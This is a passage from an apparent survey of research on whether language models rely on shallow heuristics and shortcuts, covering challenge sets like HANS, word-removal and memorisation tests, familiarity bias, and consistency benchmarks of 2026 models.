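HANS and the "and true is true" test are both classed as tests of word overlap, but their results hardly agree. Results agree better between the two tests that add a tautology, although one of them is classed as a negation test. This fits Naik and colleagues' finding that both tautologies caused errors mainly by making the sentences in each pair less alike. A test's category is therefore a weak guide to which other tests will give similar results.

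These low correlations are consistent with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, so their ordinary accuracy varied too little to predict their other scores. When models differ greatly in quality, those with higher ordinary accuracy do also score higher on some challenge sets. Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models beat older ones on both MNLI and HANS. On question paraphrases, however, pre-training raised the ordinary score but not the score on PAWS.

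Zhou and colleagues also explain why challenge-set scores vary so much between runs. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. For N examples, the variance of the accuracy is:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [sum of Var(Cᵢ) + 2 × sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all pairs]

The covariances are large when a run tends to get whole groups of examples right or wrong together. On HANS, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.51 points across runs, but it would have been only 0.10 if the examples had varied independently, so the variance was about 230 times larger. By this measure, HANS's 30,000 pairs are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, which makes sense given its 30 templates.

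### When a new dataset rewards the same shortcut

Testing a model on data from another source may not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. Suppose a model answers every "who" question with the first person named in the passage. Asked who designed the library, it answers correctly if the passage is "Tom Hale designed the library, which Anna Reed opened", but incorrectly if it is "Anna Reed opened the library, which Tom Hale designed".

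Suppose the rule works for 80% of questions in both the original dataset and a new one. A second model actually reads the passages but makes mistakes on 24% of questions, whether or not the rule works:

| | Original test | New dataset | Questions where the rule works | Questions where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-name rule | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Careful but imperfect reader | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

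The rule-following model scores higher on both datasets, and its score doesn't drop on the new one, so it looks robust. The problem is visible only when the questions are split by whether the rule gives the right answer.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on new datasets reveal reliance on shortcuts. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD by their scores on five other datasets, and again by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question or the first entity of the right type. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

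The middle column below shows how closely each dataset's ranking matched the average shortcut ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order). The last column shows how much RoBERTa-large relied on the same shortcuts after the researchers trained it on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
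|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

SearchQA and Natural Questions were poor predictors of a model's average drop, worse than SQuAD's own validation set. T5-large ranked first on Natural Questions, for example, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large.

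With ten models, two unrelated rankings would often produce a τ of 0.25 in either direction. The differences among the top four datasets are therefore too small to matter, but the gap between them and Natural Questions is probably real. Nine of the ten models had average drops between 3.6% and 5.2%, so the shortcut ranking depends on small differences. Part of a drop may also occur because the questions a shortcut can't solve are harder for other reasons.

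Štefánik and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. The last column supports the claim that shortcuts are shared, since training on any of the datasets produced some reliance on the same ones. But sharing can't fully explain the results, because training on TriviaQA produced almost five times as much reliance as training on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting it. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions also affected the rankings, though they didn't test this separately.

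### How a good average hides a rare failure

A model may fail completely on one construction and still do well on natural data, because the construction is rare. If q is the share of inputs that contain it, a the accuracy on other inputs and b the accuracy on these, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose one model is right on 90% of examples without a particular construction and wrong on every example with it, while a second model is right on 89% of both kinds. If 0.5% of a test set contains the construction, the first model scores 89.6%, slightly higher than the second. If 20% of a user's documents contain it, the first model's accuracy on them is 72% and the second's is still 89%.

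Word overlap in MNLI is a similar case. A model that got every pair like McCoy and colleagues' 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on similar data. A straight line fitted to hundreds of models' average scores can't show a failure that small, and it could fit even if all of those models made the same mistake.

### From a challenge-set score to use in practice

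The model with the better challenge-set score may not even be the better one to choose. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) tests the common assumption that a model that does better on a hard challenge set will also do better on ordinary examples of the task. The task is to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to. The challenge sets contain sentences like "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", where changing "yelled at" to "comforted" changes who "he" is.

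A prompted Llama 3.1 70B beat Maverick, a system trained for coreference resolution, on most of the challenge sets, but Maverick did better on pronouns from natural text. Maverick had trained on the same source as one of the natural-text datasets, but it also did better on others with different annotation rules. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) suggests that the challenge sets leave out part of the skill, since by design their pronouns never depend on clues such as whether a word is singular or plural. Between Llama and an older rule-based system, however, the one that did better on the challenge sets also did better on natural text, so challenge-set results can sometimes predict performance on other data.

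A tester can infer from a low HANS score that the tested model will probably mishandle similar sentences in a similar set-up. To estimate how many errors this will cause in use, the tester also needs to know the share of real inputs that contain such sentences (q) and the model's error rate on them (b). The tester can estimate q by searching a random sample of real inputs. If a sample of 10,000 contains no such sentences, q is probably below 0.03%. If it contains some, people can label them and check the model's answers to estimate b for natural sentences instead of templates. Fifty examples are enough to estimate b to within about 14 percentage points.

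If the construction being tested occurs in 40 of 10,000 inputs and the model gets half of those wrong, the construction accounts for errors on 0.2% of all inputs. That may be acceptable for sorting film reviews but not for recording who owes money to whom. The tester should also label a random sample of all the inputs, because a challenge set covers only the weaknesses its designers suspected. If the developers retrain the model, they need to measure its error rate on the construction again, since that rate can vary widely between training runs.

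## Do large language models still rely on shallow heuristics?

Most of the failures described so far come from encoders fine-tuned on a benchmark's training examples. If a prompted model has not had that training, any heuristic it follows must come from somewhere else. Its pre-training text may contain the same regularities as the benchmark, or the prompt may suggest a rule, for example through the order of the answer options. The pre-training text may also include the benchmark's items, so the model could be recalling answers instead of following a heuristic.

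*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how uneven frequencies in pre-training text could create a shortcut. Given two candidates, a model may choose the one that fits the more common association, even though the prompt supports the other. For example, if the same answer nearly always follows a famous riddle in the training text, a model may still give that answer after someone changes the riddle.

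### Sentences without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether current models can label sentence pairs that have lost much of their meaning. They removed whole classes of words from MNLI and from Adversarial NLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model. Without its nouns, "A boat sank in the Pacific" becomes "A sank in the". In earlier work, people found many such pairs difficult or impossible to label.

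Because the models start from different scores, the researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the accuracy on complete pairs, s_pert the accuracy on altered pairs, and c the accuracy expected by chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on complete MNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed; chance is 33.3%. It kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, so R is 72%.

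| Model | MNLI accuracy | R without nouns | Adversarial NLI accuracy | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
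| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

When the nouns were removed, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa's Adversarial NLI figures come from a larger version of the model, trained partly on that dataset. Model size made little difference to the share kept. OLMo 3 32B was 10 points more accurate than OLMo 3 7B on complete Adversarial NLI pairs, but the two kept similar shares.

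Removing words also made some models give the same answer more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of complete pairs. Raw accuracy would give it an R of only 22%. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs before picking the highest, which raised R to 49%. They had no such scores for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so their figures may be too low.

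Clues in the hypotheses may not be the only reason the datasets differ. Removing numerals left R at 96% or higher for the four open-weight models on MNLI but lowered it to between 65% and 71% on Adversarial NLI. The correct label in Adversarial NLI evidently depends more often on a specific fact, so removing a noun would lower R more there even if neither dataset contained any clues.

### Did the models remember the test?

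MNLI has been public since 2017, so a model might recognise a damaged pair because it saw the original during pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways. They hid a word that occurred nowhere else in a pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it, which it did for 29% of MNLI pairs and 27% to 34% of Adversarial NLI pairs. They also measured the probability that two models assigned to the least expected words in each item. Finally, they searched the public pre-training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word matches.

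MNLI did not stand out on any of these measures. The search found the premises of about 72% of pairs in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, which use Wikipedia passages, but 21% of pairs in MNLI. The models had therefore seen more of the source text for Adversarial NLI, the dataset on which they were less robust. Within each dataset, the models lost about as much accuracy on pairs whose premises were in the pre-training data as on the other pairs. Of 80 such comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance would produce about 4.

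These checks are weaker than they look, because training on a premise from Wikipedia doesn't teach a model the label given to a crowd worker's hypothesis. Training on copies of whole pairs would, but the search found only 18 of MNLI's 448 long hypotheses, too few for a comparison, and it would miss paraphrased copies. RoBERTa is better evidence against memorisation, since it was the most robust model on MNLI and learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not its test pairs.

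Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separated MNLI's easy pairs from its hard ones with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If models rely on the same shortcuts as the classifier, removing nouns should hurt the easy pairs less, because clues such as "never" remain. The easy pairs did lose less accuracy than the hard ones, by 7.5 points in OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 in OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 in Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", "no" and "never", the easy pairs lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones.

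The other models didn't follow this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs when the nouns were missing. It may use clues that the classifier can't represent, such as word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to do better on inferences involving metaphors when the two sentences shared more wording. That is only a correlation, and the pairs with less overlap were paraphrases that may have been harder for other reasons.

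### New pairs that no model had seen

The most direct test of memorisation uses new sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write the hypotheses. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out well-known clues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which every label matched the intended one. This left 368 pairs: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without the known clues and 52 from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

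| Model | Without nouns: MNLI style | Without nouns: no known clues | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: no known clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
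| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

All the figures are values of R. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested kept more on the other pairs.

Memorisation can't explain this pattern, since the models had never seen the pairs. Some of the gaps are small, however. With so few pairs, the standard error of the difference between two R values is about 8 points, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point lead without nouns is weak evidence on its own. The reversals are larger, at 12 to 26 points. The hypotheses without known clues were also longer, which may have left more useful words when only nouns and verbs remained. But the extra length would also have helped those pairs when the nouns were missing, and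 they did worse in that condition.

Results on the new pairs probably overstate how many clues a model finds in MNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% of MNLI itself. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that hypotheses written by language models reveal more about the label than those written by people. They also found that a classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on another language model's than on SNLI. Different language models therefore leave similar clues, and instructions that rule out negation may not remove all of them, since the hypothesis-only classifier still scored 41.9% on the supposedly clue-free pairs.

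On complete pairs without the known clues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can draw these inferences without those clues, at least when the inferences are easy. This limits what the word-removal results show about ordinary use, because a model may fall back on "never" when half the sentence is missing but still compare the full meanings when it has both sentences.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, seemed to be an exception. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, but the researchers tested only 400 pairs per task, so the gap could be due to chance. They write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on Adversarial NLI, but Mistral Large 3 kept 36% and 23%, which is less than twice as much. Grok and Mistral are the only language models without corrected scores, so the scoring may explain part of Grok's result.

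Grok 4.7 behaved like the other models on the new pairs. On those written in MNLI's style, it lost 22.7 points less when the hypothesis-only classifier got the pair right, and the difference was reliable. Results from one model on a small sample can't show what reasoning models do in general, but they give no reason to think that reasoning makes a model ignore the clues.

### When the conclusion is already familiar

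Pre-training can also make a model judge entailment by whether the hypothesis sounds true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) found this in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now several generations old.

They started with premise-hypothesis pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer supports the hypothesis. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. The three models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they already considered the hypothesis true. In a manual check, about a tenth of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, which seems too few to explain a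 doubling.

Names appeared to trigger the memories. Replacing the people and places in both sentences with others of the same type doesn't change whether one sentence entails the other. Yet the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more text about a name a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about that name.

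They found another heuristic by replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X". The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. This heuristic often works, because specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and a specific statement tends to entail a more general one. For instance, someone who sprints also runs.

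On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where familiarity suggested the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it suggested the wrong one. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, so the reliance on familiarity probably began in pre-training.

Current models have also learned many facts that they can use instead of reading a passage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five current models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, without the passages that contain the evidence. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier found no usable clues in the questions, so the models most likely relied on facts they had already learned.

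It is acceptable for a model to answer a medical question from prior knowledge if the answer is right, but when a user asks what a particular contract or staff handbook implies, it is a mistake to answer with what such documents usually contain. BioASQ doesn't test models on evidence that contradicts their prior knowledge, so these results don't show whether newer models still have the bias found in 2023.

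### Knowing the numbers and following the cue

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately. Each model would have been right more often if it had compared its own numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons.

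Lehmann and colleagues suspected that three cues influenced the models' answers: which name came first, which was more popular by page views, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues often point to the right answer. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is high. The researchers therefore selected comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each cue, they divided accuracy when it pointed to the right answer by accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

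Order had a larger effect than popularity or association. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in its preferred position. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. The largest models were about 1.5 times as accurate when they had the right numbers. For the smallest models, a statistical formula using only the cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

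The largest models relied more on their own numerical estimates when these were far apart or close to the truth, whereas the smallest models made almost no such distinction. The largest models' approach is sensible, since a person with only a vague idea of two cities' populations might also pick the more famous one, and would often be right. The errors that matter are those where a model had good estimates and still followed the cue.

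Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and their choices agreed more often with their own numbers. Agreement was still far from complete, partly because some answers hit the 1,024-token limit. In a sample of the reasoning that the researchers read, the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether it used a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers found features inside the network for adding numbers of roughly that size, alongside others that did exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described only the standard method of carrying digits. Because the answer was correct, neither the score nor the explanation would have revealed the approximation.

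### Small changes to simple problems

If a model has learned how to solve a problem, changing the numbers shouldn't matter much. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a puzzle in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is seven, because she is also his sister.

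The models date from 2023 to early 2025. In the main comparison of models that don't reason at length, GPT-4o did best, with 59% correct over four sets of numbers, while GPT-4's accuracy varied from almost 0% on one set to almost 100% on another. Yet the models did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the puzzle, so neither the arithmetic nor the vocabulary caused the errors.

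This is strong evidence that something irrelevant to the puzzle affected the answers, but it doesn't identify a heuristic. The word-overlap tests predicted which wrong answer a model would give, whereas nobody has explained why GPT-4 could solve the puzzle with one family and not with another. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

Exposure to a puzzle may hide the weakness. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the original puzzle almost every time but did poorly on a similar, unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original produced the same pattern, so leaked test items could be the cause. This explanation is less convincing for Claude, because the puzzle became public in May 2024 and the model came out in June.

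Models trained to reason did better, though most were still inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 was right 58.8% of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings, compared with 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on three versions, and changing the numbers affected their accuracy only slightly. The main failure was therefore already less pronounced in the best reasoning models of early 2025.

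Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model can no longer succeed by recognising an answer it associates with the question.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, an earlier version of the study, report these results in English on MMLU, which is public, and on a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public:

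| Model | MMLU | MMLU, altered | Private questions | Private questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

GPT-3.5's scores are the clearest sign of a heuristic. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 9% means that it avoided the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned from their pre-training text that this option is rarely correct.

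The smaller drops are harder to interpret, because the altered questions are harder even for a model that isn't recalling anything. A model that recognises the right answer to an original question can ignore the other options, but to answer the altered version it has to reject all three. If it can reject each wrong option 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. A drop of 15 or 20 points could therefore reflect gaps in knowledge.

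Accuracy mostly fell further on the public questions than on the private ones, which the researchers attributed partly to the models' exposure to MMLU. Differences in subject between the two sets may also have contributed. The researchers found that a model's size poorly predicted how far its accuracy fell, but that recent models trained to reason lost much less.

### Consistency in the models of late 2026

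*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer models on questions that most people find easy. The exam has 136 groups of four similar questions, 544 in all, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

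The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the sixteen-answer measure. Much of this drop occurs because the measure requires every answer in a group to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries. If it always gave the same answer to a given question and its errors fell on unrelated questions, it would get all four questions in a group right about 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). It actually scored 92.4%, so its answers hardly varied between attempts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied.

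People aren't perfectly consistent either. On the one question per group that people also answered, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. At that rate, someone answering four such questions would get all of them right only about 68% of the time, if the errors were unrelated. The comparison is rough because Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on whole groups. Their selection also favours people, because they kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly and at least one earlier model had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they didn't affect that first selection, but the tested models' answers did influence which questions the researchers later dropped.

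Most of the remaining errors have little to do with language. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the sixteen-answer measure for groups of questions without images, compared with 64% to 89% for groups with images. Errors in perceiving images are a real weakness, but they don't show whether a model follows shallow heuristics when it reads.

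Some of the other errors seem to come from shallow heuristics. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. These make up about 440 of the 58,752 responses, or roughly 0.8%, on questions chosen because earlier models had found them difficult. The figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes. A second language model assigned the same main cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors.

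Larger models now almost never make mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reordering letters, when they are free to reason. The five smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 such failures. In some of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

However, the larger models depend on reasoning for this. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the sixteen-answer measure at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98.3% to 57.2%. A user who lowers reasoning effort to save time or money may therefore bring back failures that appear fixed in the headline scores. On questions about images, extra effort helped much less, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

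Models improved quickly within 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 54.2% on the sixteen-answer measure, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. But averages can still hide failures that many models share. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong responses. Something in it apparently misled models from several companies, even though they nearly always solved the other three versions.
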